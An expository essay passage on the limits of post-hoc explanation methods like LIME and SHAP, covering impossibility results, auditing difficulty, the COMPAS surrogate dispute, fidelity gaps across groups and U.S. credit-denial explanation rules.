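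If the applicant knows only that the model f is differentiable, LIME is no better than the gradient at predicting the model's output for the next applicant. Another differentiable function can match f on all of LIME's perturbations, and so produce the same weights and R², while taking any value for the next applicant.

Scoring the surrogate on fresh perturbations would not change this, because the score is an average. The paper's result on anchors shows the same problem. An anchor is an if-then rule reported with its precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as x0. When the model can be a tree of any depth, an anchor with 100% precision is informative, but one with 95% precision is not, because any particular applicant might be one of the exceptions. Similarly, a guaranteed limit on the surrogate's largest error in a neighborhood would be informative,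 but its average error is not.

This standard is very strict because it counts only what the applicant can rule out with certainty. An average error supports statements about probability. If a surrogate has an RMSE of 0.04 on some distribution, at most one input in nine from that distribution can have an error of 0.12 or more. That bound is useful to an auditor who samples from the distribution, but less so to an applicant with one particular change in mind, because that change is not a random draw. Günther and colleagues leave a high-probability version of their theory to future work.

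### SHAP and random guessing

Günther and colleagues find that SHAP is also uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, even though it depends on the values of f far from x0. It is uninformative even for sums of single-feature trees, where it correctly gives each feature's contribution at x0. It becomes informative once the applicant knows a limit on the depth of the tree.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, had already proved a related result about specific questions that people use attributions to answer. It covers every method with two properties:

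- The method is complete if the attributions add up to f(x0) minus f's average output on some baseline distribution.
- It is linear if, whenever f is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the slopes of f along a path from a baseline to x0.

The problem is easiest to see when debt is the only feature. If f is 0.80 for the applicant and averages 0.30 over the bank's customers, completeness requires the attribution to be 0.50. This holds whether f rises or falls with debt near the applicant, as long as the outputs for distant customers keep the average at 0.30. Linearity extends this to many features. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any attribution is compatible with any behavior of f within a chosen distance of x0. They assume that the baseline includes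 inputs beyond that distance and that the class of models is flexible enough, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

People use a linear surrogate to tell whether the model f responds to small changes in a feature, whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output (recourse), and whether f uses a feature that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

In each task, the user has to decide from the attribution which of two kinds of model f is. Specificity is the user's chance of being right about the hardest model of the first kind, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. The theorem says that

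specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would score exactly 1.

This is a worst-case result, but the errors need not be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues give the simpler example of f(x) = a·xⁿ − x at x0 = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If x averages zero over the baseline and xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs at least 28% of the time.

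#### Why the theorem does not cover LIME

The theorem does not apply to LIME, because LIME is not complete: its weights do not have to add up to f(x0) minus an average. The proof also relies on changing f far from x0, which does not affect a LIME fit if all the perturbations are close to x0. The regression form of SHAP also fits a linear surrogate to perturbations, but its kernel forces the weights to add up to that difference, so the theorem covers it.

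LIME can be unreliable even though the theorem does not cover it. For example, when x0 lies midway between two decision boundaries, a linear fit can give the only relevant feature a weight of zero, so a user would fail the third task.

Bilodeau and colleagues also compared the methods in an experiment. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested the methods on recourse and sensitivity to a feature, using 20 cases per dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing almost everywhere. LIME, plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to random guessing on the images.

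The recourse test put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage by taking a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. That is often wrong even for a linear model, because the SHAP value has the opposite sign from the coefficient for anyone whose feature is below its average. This may also be why integrated gradients did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since nobody is below the minimum. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it holds however the user interprets the attribution.

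The image results are weak evidence about LIME because the experiment used only 100 perturbations to fit at least 784 weights, one per pixel. But a shortage of perturbations cannot explain why exact gradients failed on the same images.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then querying the model f. An applicant who wants to know the effect of one specific change needs only one query. A question about every possible change in a range requires more queries, and the answer is certain only if we know a limit on how fast f can vary.

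Suppose all features run from 0 to 1 and f never changes by more than the largest change in any feature. We want to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can raise the output by 0.01 or more. For one feature, three evenly spaced queries are enough. Every increase up to 0.05 is within 0.0084 of one of them, so if any increase raised the output by 0.01, the nearest query would also show a rise.

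For ten features that can change together, the same grid has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random queries give a 90% chance of detection, but their calculation leaves out sensitive spots at the edge of the range, which random queries are less likely to hit. For the bank's forty features, the grid would have about 12 quintillion points. Direct queries are therefore a practical way to reach certainty only for questions about a few features.

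### Consistency between explanations

The results so far concern one explanation, or several that each describe a different input. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) instead looks at inputs that receive the same explanation. It defines consistency as the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that another input the explanation applies to gets the same prediction, even if that input received a different explanation. Sufficiency is hard to define for LIME because a list of weights does not show which other inputs it applies to.

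SHAP is perfectly consistent because its values and the average output add up to the prediction, so two inputs with the same SHAP values must have the same output. LIME is not always consistent, which Dasgupta and colleagues show with a version of XOR that returns 1 if two features have the same sign. The inputs (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) are in different classes, but LIME gives both inputs the same weights, 0 for the first feature and 0.44 for the second. This happens because LIME explains the predicted class in each case, so stating the class next to the weights would remove the conflict.

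That remedy also shows that an explanation only has to include the prediction to be consistent, so even "f returns 0.80 for you" is consistent. To be informative, an explanation has to contain something more than the prediction.

Consistency can be measured only when some inputs share an explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every input gets a different explanation, no finite sample can distinguish a perfectly consistent method from one with a consistency of 0.5. Even when explanations repeat, the sample has to be large. When the researchers used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves to explain itself, its true consistency was 1, but they needed 4,300 cases before the estimate reached 0.9.

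LIME's weights almost never repeat exactly, so its estimated consistency was about 0 on all six datasets tested. Rounding the weights to one decimal place raised it to 0.77 on the Adult census data. That is less impressive than it looks, because giving everyone the same explanation would score about 0.63 if f's predictions split three to one, as the incomes do.

### Checking explanations from outside

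An auditor who does not trust the bank might collect many applicants' decisions and explanations and compare them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases the auditor needs. In their framework, an explanation consists of a region around x0 and a simple classifier that should match f there. The explanation's local loss is the share of real inputs in the region on which the classifier and f disagree. The auditor wants to know how many of the bank's explanations have a local loss above some limit, but sees only a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations.

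The number of cases an auditor needs depends mainly on λ, the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that roughly 1/λ cases are necessary and that a number of this order is sufficient. If each region contains 1% of applicants, a sample of 10,000 includes about 100 from each, so the auditor can see how often an explanation fails. If a region contains one applicant in a million, the same sample probably includes nobody else from that region, in which case the auditor can't tell whether the bank made the explanation up.

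A linear explanation may be accurate only over a tiny region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres with slightly different radii, where f assigns the middle sphere to one class and the other two to another. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either disagrees with f on at least a sixth of the inputs or covers at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With forty features, that fraction is about one applicant in four quintillion. The example is artificial, but the difficulty is familiar, because a region small enough to avoid too much curvature often contains too few people.

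SHAP does not fit the framework because its values do not come with a region. LIME fits only if the bank also discloses the region. Even explanations that pass the audit could match f locally and still mislead in some other way.

The auditor needs many samples because they cannot choose the inputs. An auditor who could query f and generate realistic inputs inside the region could estimate a 10% disagreement rate to within two percentage points with about 900 queries, however small the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that the only solution is to give the auditor more access to the model.

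### Whether real models are this complicated

The functions in these proofs look contrived. Training is very unlikely to produce a model that is smooth everywhere except for a spike at the next applicant, so one could argue that real models are simple enough for surrogates to be informative.

There is some evidence for this. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that local methods did better on their tabular data because the networks trained on it were quite simple. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos got close linear fits on two of their eight datasets, which would be unlikely if f varied wildly near most inputs.

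But linear surrogates fitted the same type of network much worse on the other six, and in Qin and colleagues' experiments, changing only the training procedure determined whether a tangent fitted well. So knowing what kind of model the bank uses, or even what data it used, is not enough to tell how far a slope can be trusted.

The reply also fails to address part of the argument by Günther and colleagues, which does not assume that f is complicated. F represents what the recipient knows, so even a simple model has uninformative explanations if nobody has told the applicant about its simplicity. The bank would have to measure how simple the model is and report this with the explanation, as a limit on curvature or on the surrogate's largest error.

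How much this matters depends on how the explanation is used. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help with exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. A developer can check a conclusion by running the model, but a refused applicant usually cannot, and may spend a year paying off a debt that did not cause the refusal.

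## The case against surrogates in high-stakes decisions

The bank could avoid surrogates by using a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should do so whenever they can. She reasons that a surrogate that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary, so any surrogate in use must sometimes be wrong. Because users cannot tell when it is wrong, she argues, they can trust neither the surrogate nor the model. She adds that an interpretable model, one simple enough to serve as its own explanation, often predicts just as well.

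### Whether a surrogate must be wrong

The first step works for a surrogate of the whole model. If g gave the same output as f for every possible applicant, the bank could replace f with g.

A surrogate can have perfect local fidelity without making the model redundant. In a ReLU network, the tangent can match the network's scores exactly near one input, but the network is still needed for other inputs. Replacing the digit-recognition network discussed earlier would have taken at least 10,000 tangents.

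Rudin's reasoning also doesn't show how large the error is. In the loan example, g differs from f by 0.02 for the applicant and by at most 0.08 on any mask. Whether an error of this size is acceptable depends on what the applicant does with the explanation.

### Whether the user can tell

Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then incorrect, and because users cannot tell which ones, they cannot trust any of them.

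The bank can identify the tenth of applications on which the outputs of f and g disagree by running both on every application, and it can withhold the explanation in those cases. An applicant who receives both the 0.80 and the full surrogate can make the same comparison by adding up the weights, but cannot check whether f would respond to a change as g predicts. Anyone who can query f can check a particular change, so Rudin's premise holds mainly for people without that access, including most people subject to high-stakes decisions made with models.

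They might still notice that an explanation looks wrong. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people to label tweets as offensive or not, and kept 286 of them for the analysis. Participants labeled 15 tweets alone, then labeled the same tweets again with suggestions from a classifier. Some saw four highlighted words that really did determine the classifier's output, some saw randomly chosen words, and some saw no highlights. The table gives their average self-reported trust:

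| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights reduced trust in the middling classifier, but people trusted the best one equally with either kind. Accuracy mattered more than fidelity throughout.

Their behavior was different. When the 97%-accurate classifier contradicted a correct label, participants switched to its wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. Faithful explanations may have made people more willing to follow the classifier's mistakes. However, each participant had only about one chance to make this error, and Papenmeier and colleagues consider the measure ambiguous.

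The random words were also easy to recognize as poor explanations, because many made no sense as reasons. A poor surrogate usually gives plausible features, such as debt and income, the wrong weights. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test explanations that look sensible but misrepresent the model.

### The same outputs for different reasons

Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can agree with the original model on nearly every case and still use different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and ignores race. If race is correlated with both, a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant would then read that the model predicted an arrest "because they are black", which is false. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

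How serious this is depends on where the surrogate's inputs come from. When LIME's tabular sampler generates them, a feature that f ignores gets a weight of about zero. But in real records, such a feature can predict the outputs well, as the credit limit did in the earlier example. The danger is greatest when outside researchers can't query the model and have only its outputs for real people.

The error can also run the other way, with a surrogate that leaves out a feature the model does use. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how people react to this. They built a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and wrote three sets of rules that each agreed with it on 97% to 99% of held-out cases. They then asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of the explanations:

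| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race and gender | 10% |
| Explanation without race and gender | 70% |
| The same, with features the students considered relevant | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to be luck. Warning the students that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the gap. The fidelity scores would not have helped either, because they were high for all three explanations. Someone can therefore deliberately produce an explanation that makes a model look harmless.

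In a separate test, six more students could explore several explanations of the same model, and only one student trusted the model. All of the explanations in this study described the whole model, so the results apply to local surrogates only by analogy.

### ProPublica's regression

The best-known dispute over a surrogate concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica investigated whether the scores were biased against black defendants.

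For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the 2013 and 2014 scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. It kept the 11,757 people whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong.

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and 5 or more counts as medium or high risk. For 6,172 defendants, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the score was at least 5. This is a surrogate of the whole model, fitted to real cases. Its coefficients are added on the log-odds scale, and the comparison is with a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge:

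| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.31 |
| Over 45 | −1.36 |
| Black | 0.48 |
| Female | 0.22 |
| Each prior offense | 0.27 |
| Misdemeanor charge | −0.31 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.69 |

ProPublica concluded that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants with the same history to get a higher score. That figure is correct for a man in the comparison group with no prior offenses and no new offense within two years. Under the regression, he has an 18% chance of a higher score if he is white and 26% if he is black. With ten prior offenses, the chances are 76% and 84%, so the black defendant is only 10% more likely to get a higher score.

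ProPublica also compared scores with later arrests. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been scored as higher risk. These error rates do not depend on the regression, so a flaw in the surrogate would not invalidate them.

### How age changes the conclusion

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica's regression handled age badly and that this may explain the race coefficient. In their 2018 preprint, they said ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. The published paper correctly describes three age groups, with the same effect for everyone in a group.

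To recover the real effect of age without the formula, they started from Northpointe's practitioner guide, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest lower the result. The lowest possible score at any age should therefore belong to someone first arrested at that age with no other risk factors. If the dataset contains such people at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age shows the effect of age alone. Under the guide's formula, that edge would be a straight line.

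For the general score, the edge falls more slowly as age increases, by 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it falls even faster among the youngest people, by 0.205 points per year up to about age 22. These estimates come from about a hundred people for each score and assume that those people had no risk factors missing from the data.

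By this estimate, a 25-year-old scores nearly 0.9 points higher than a 45-year-old on the general score because of age alone, but ProPublica's regression puts both in its middle age group and treats their ages as identical. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants in the middle group were three years younger than white defendants in that group, they would score up to 0.17 points higher because of age. The regression doesn't adjust for age differences within the group, so this effect can end up in the coefficient for race.

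Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated age effect and tried to predict what remained of the general score, with and without race as a feature. The table gives the RMSE for four methods:

| Method | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

Race improved the predictions only slightly, which suggests that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

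The small improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. If we treat race as two equally sized groups, a drop in RMSE from 0.573 to 0.562 corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 points between the groups. For defendants in their twenties, a four-year age difference corresponds to a gap of the same size. Such a gap would not prove that COMPAS uses race, because it could come from questions about work or education. The data contained only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score, and none about work, education or drug use.

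The same approach also found only a weak dependence on criminal history, which COMPAS officially includes, so it could miss other inputs too. Rudin and colleagues have good reason to reject ProPublica's inference from the coefficient, but their results do not establish that race has no effect beyond age and criminal history. A more direct test would be to put their age curve into ProPublica's regression and measure how far the race coefficient falls.

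The dispute shows how a surrogate's fixed form can mislead. When that form cannot capture one feature's effect, the surrogate adds part of the effect to the weight of a correlated feature, and the overall fit may not reveal the error. Because both surrogates were global, the dispute is not evidence about how well a linear fit works near one defendant.

### The published replies

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica relied on faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important error in ProPublica's datasets on reoffending within two years. ProPublica published a technical response to Northpointe in 2016, and equivant published a further defense of COMPAS in 2024. Both are on the reading list of CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*.

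Northpointe also replied to the paper on age. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote Northpointe's representatives, who called the formula in the guide "clearly informal" and said that the transformation of variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker take this to mean that age may indeed enter the formula nonlinearly. Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas they had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history, which supports the suspicion that the earlier weak result came partly from the data.

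Rudin calculates that if each of the questionnaire's more than 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, over half of all questionnaires contain an error. For 130 entries, the share is 73%. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the 137 items do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 items, which lowers the share of scores with an error to at most 23%.

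A surrogate would be of little use to many people subject to high-stakes decisions. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner who found a mistake on his COMPAS form after the authorities had denied him parole. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. To show this, he needed the formula itself or a second run with the corrected answer.

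The alternative can be simple. The CORELS algorithm produced three rules from the Florida data. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three prior offenses. Rudin reports that these rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

### Whether an interpretable model does as well

Rudin claims that complicated and simple models usually perform about equally on structured data with meaningful features, such as loan applications. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data. In a 2018 competition on credit risk, the organizers asked for a black box plus an explanation, but interpretable models were just as accurate.

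Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect simple models that fit well in many fields. When many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin calls the collection of such models the Rashomon set, and does not offer the argument as proof that a simple one exists for any given problem.

The COMPAS comparison is a favorable case for simple models. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS classified about 65% of people correctly, and predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55%. If the available features contain so little information about the outcome, using a complicated model can improve predictions only slightly. Equal accuracy in this case is therefore weak evidence that simple models would do as well on problems where complicated models predict well.

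Even on tabular data, an interpretable model may not match the accuracy of a black box. In Amparore and colleagues' caffeine example, the linear and logistic models were far less accurate than the neural network. A short list of rules might have narrowed that gap, but this would have to be tested by training one.

Images are a harder case for interpretable models. Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from the training images, and reports that they are about as accurate as ordinary networks. But an ordinary deep network still computes the quantities being compared, so people can interpret only the last step. Enouen and Liu found that additive models, which are easier to interpret, were much less accurate than ordinary networks on bird photographs. For general-purpose language models, no known interpretable model is a realistic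 substitute.

Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Its advantage is that it leaves open whether those methods can match the black box. If the bank found that a readable model predicted defaults as well as f, it would have little reason to give the applicant a surrogate. If f were much better, the bank could weigh the extra accuracy against the drawback of explanations that only approximate f.

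Outsiders cannot choose which model an institution uses. ProPublica could not make Florida's courts replace COMPAS with another score, and imitating COMPAS was one of the few ways to study it.

### Surrogates for debugging

Surrogates are easier to defend as a source of hypotheses, since a developer can test a hypothesis by running the model. Rudin is skeptical even of this use, because an incomplete explanation leaves the developer with two models to troubleshoot. But Rudin also describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine. She accepts that even a black box with an explanation would have exposed this problem.

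Recent work offers some support. In 2025, Kang and colleagues found a combination of words behind a language model's wrong answers to the trolley problem, which is a testable hypothesis of this kind. In the 2026 experiment by Conti and colleagues, a developer could have used LIME to learn that the forest relied on redundant features, although the researchers had created those features.

In the 2025 test by Lee, Wong and colleagues, a language model had a fault that depended on a single word. Querying the model directly, by removing one word at a time, identified that word much more clearly than LIME did.

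Testing a hypothesis protects a developer against false alarms, but not against faults that the surrogate misses. In Carmichael and Scheirer's test on Boston house prices, for example, LIME barely registered the effect of the race-based feature.

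## Unequal fidelity across groups and the demands of regulators

Suppose the bank checks, for every applicant, whether f and the surrogate agree on approval or refusal. They agree for 95% of a large group and 65% of a small one that makes up a tenth of applicants. Average agreement is high, at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 65% = 92%, but people in the small group are seven times as likely to get an explanation that contradicts the decision they received, and they get 44% of all such explanations.

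Average fidelity across all applicants can hide low fidelity for one group, just as average fidelity over a neighborhood can hide a bad fit near x0.

### Measured gaps

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four datasets. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, and explained both with LIME, SHAP and two surrogates of the whole model (a sum of single-feature curves and a small decision tree). One of their scores is the share of held-out people for whom the surrogate and the model pick the same class. For LIME, the gaps in percentage points were:

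| Predicted outcome | Groups | Between groups, logistic regression | Between groups, neural network | Worst group below average, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |

Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so the averages did little to reveal the differences between groups. The 21.4 figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 4.4 over five repetitions. The test set had only about 2,000 students, and the smallest of the five groups may have included few of them.

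The majority group can have the less faithful surrogates. With two groups, the worse-off group's fidelity falls below the average by the gap between the groups times the other group's share of the data. In the income data, the shortfall is 6.9 and the gap is 20.6, so the other group's share is about a third. Women make up about a third of the dataset, so men had the less faithful surrogates.

The size of the gap also depends on how fidelity is measured. By AUC, the neural network's fidelity gap on the income data was only 3.0 points. LIME therefore ranked men almost as well as women but put many more of them on the wrong side of the 50% threshold, perhaps because more men had outputs close to it.

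SHAP's gaps were zero because it matches f at x0 by design when it keeps every feature. The bank could also close every gap in the table for LIME by adding a constant to each surrogate, without changing the weights that applicants read. When Balagopalan and colleagues shortened the explanations, SHAP's gaps appeared and LIME's grew, so shorter explanations may be less equal across groups as well as less faithful.

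Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested the choice of features more directly. Like Han and colleagues, they altered the features that an explanation ranked low and measured how much f's output changed. In this case, they added a little noise to all but the top five features. They used this measure and four others to score six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and MAPLE, on data about German borrowers, students and COMPAS defendants.

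Of 162 combinations of score, method, model and dataset, 30 showed a significant difference between groups, while chance would produce about eight. LIME had 3 in its 27 combinations, SHAP had 8 and MAPLE had 1. Dai and colleagues conclude that complex models make disparities more likely, but their 30 cases split evenly between logistic regressions and neural networks, and all three of LIME's were for logistic regressions. Their plots support the conclusion better, because they show wider gaps for neural networks. The noise test can also give a group a worse score even if its explanations are just as good, because f's output changes more where f is steep.

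Later work confirms that gaps exist but does not establish how large or common they are. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) reports significant gender differences in 57% of combinations for LIME and 59% for SHAP, far more than Dai and colleagues found.

A language model that turns the weights into sentences can add its own errors. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found that some models described feature values such as having no checking account as unfavorable because they sounded unfavorable, even when their SHAP values were favorable. The accuracy of these descriptions differed between social groups in 19 cases, none involving Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

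### Suspected causes and attempted remedies

Balagopalan and colleagues found the largest gaps for the income and bar-exam models, which were also the least fair. To test whether unfairness was the cause, they retrained two neural networks so that their predictions depended less on group. For the tree surrogate of the bar-exam network, the gap in agreement fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

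They also tried removing information about the group. When they used ten features that revealed almost nothing about a patient's sex, the agreement gaps for intensive care fell to 0.6 points or less, though AUC gaps of up to 6.6 remained for trees. The same step made the bar-exam models predict one outcome for everybody, a result any surrogate can copy.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated data to vary one cause at a time. LIME's fidelity gaps between groups grew when the training data covered only part of a group's range, when the features related to the outcome differently in the two groups, and when the model lacked a feature that affected the outcome. The effects were stronger for neural networks. LIME fits its surrogate without using the true outcomes, so these problems must affect the surrogate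 indirectly, by changing the shape of f or the data from which LIME's sampler takes its ranges.

The remedies have had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted each LIME surrogate twice, giving more weight the second time to the perturbations the first fit had misclassified. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of one or two points often remained. For the tree surrogates, they repeated examples from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This did not help on most datasets, and it considerably widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive care data.

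Whether such gaps harm anyone is less certain. In a simulation of law school admissions, Balagopalan and colleagues estimated that unequal explanations could cause over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. They took the effect of explanations on decisions from an experiment on a different task, so the number is only illustrative. Closing the gaps might not be enough. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that equal attributions do not guarantee that all groups can understand and act on them equally well.

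### What an audit needs from a surrogate

An applicant who contests a refusal needs a finding about f, not only about g, and it has to concern their own case. An auditor looking for discrimination also needs findings about f, and unequal errors can distort these. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

(gap between groups in g) − (gap in f) = difference in the average error of g

where each gap is the difference between the groups' average outputs and the error is g − f. Suppose f gives one group an average risk of 0.30 and another 0.40. If the surrogates are right on average for the first group but 0.08 too low for the second, they show a gap of only 0.02. Equal average errors would prevent this, but they would not guarantee equal fidelity, because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

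### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) add in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the bank has little reason to provide an explanation that helps the applicant win. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, where the two sides want different things. There, the bank can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and f itself, and each choice can change the explanation without anyone falsifying it.

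Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output, so an examiner has no basis for calling a bank's choice of explanation wrong. In one of their examples, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions, yet the two models' SHAP values could differ for a patient on whom they agreed. In another, the SHAP values of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

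Their second argument is that an examiner has to query f to find out whether an explanation matches it. An examiner who can query f can look for discrimination directly, without using the explanation.

A regulator could answer the first argument by fixing the method, the neighborhood and the score in advance. Some surrogates would then be measurably better than others, although the bank would still choose f. The second argument works well when there is a specific suspicion to test, but less well for an open-ended search, where a surrogate can suggest what to try. Bordt and colleagues leave room for this by accepting that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

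### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Even a faithful surrogate may not give an applicant enough to successfully contest a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what follows if an explanation conflicts with common sense.

Suppose LIME gives debt a weight of −0.01 per percentage point, although more debt can only raise the true risk. If the perturbations vary debt independently of the other features, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the debt term in the surrogate g has a variance of (0.01 × 10)² = 0.01. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if g's mean squared error is below 0.01, the model f must give a wrong probability somewhere in the neighborhood. If f never fell as debt rose, g's negative debt term would make that error at least 0.01.

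The theorem does not locate the error. The applicant's own 0.80 could be exactly right, and the wrong probability might not change anybody's decision. Most models are wrong somewhere, so Freiesleben and colleagues consider this too weak to overturn a refusal. They propose three kinds of evidence that could do so:

- **Conflicting models.** The bank trains many models by the same process, and they disagree about the applicant. If 30 of 100 would approve, then at least 30% of the models are wrong about this person, whichever decision is right.
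- **Incorrect data.** The applicant proves that an entry is wrong and that f would approve the corrected application.
- **Evidence the model did not use.** A student accused of cheating, for example, produces earlier drafts of the essay.

The first kind is weaker than the others because 70 of the 100 models in the example still refuse the applicant. It also requires the bank to train all 100. None of the three relies on a surrogate, but the second requires access to the applicant's data and to f.

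Explanations would be more useful under a less demanding standard. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence sufficient to overturn a decision from evidence sufficient to trigger a review, and adopts the second standard. The paper discusses statements such as "with $5,000 more income, you would have been approved", not LIME, but by its standard an implausible weight from a faithful surrogate might justify a review. However, if most models have errors somewhere, many refusals would qualify.

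Huang and Grote are pessimistic about explanations that the institution selects. They recommend letting people query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker. The limit protects private data and makes the model harder to copy. They also describe a hiring model that would reject an applicant if only their race or only their gender were different, but would interview them if both were. A list of separate weights could miss this interaction.

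### What authorities ask for

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using complex algorithms "must provide specific and accurate explanations" when they refuse credit (CFPB, 2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the accompanying circular applied this requirement even to models so complex that the lender could not accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) dealt with lenders that pick a reason from a sample form even though it does not accurately describe why they refused credit.

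The CFPB withdrew the first circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It probably withdrew the second at the same time, since WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* mentions the withdrawal of multiple documents on credit denials by AI. Lenders must still give applicants specific reasons for a denial, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the circulars interpreted, remains law. But they no longer have the bureau's guidance that a model's complexity does not excuse them from doing so.

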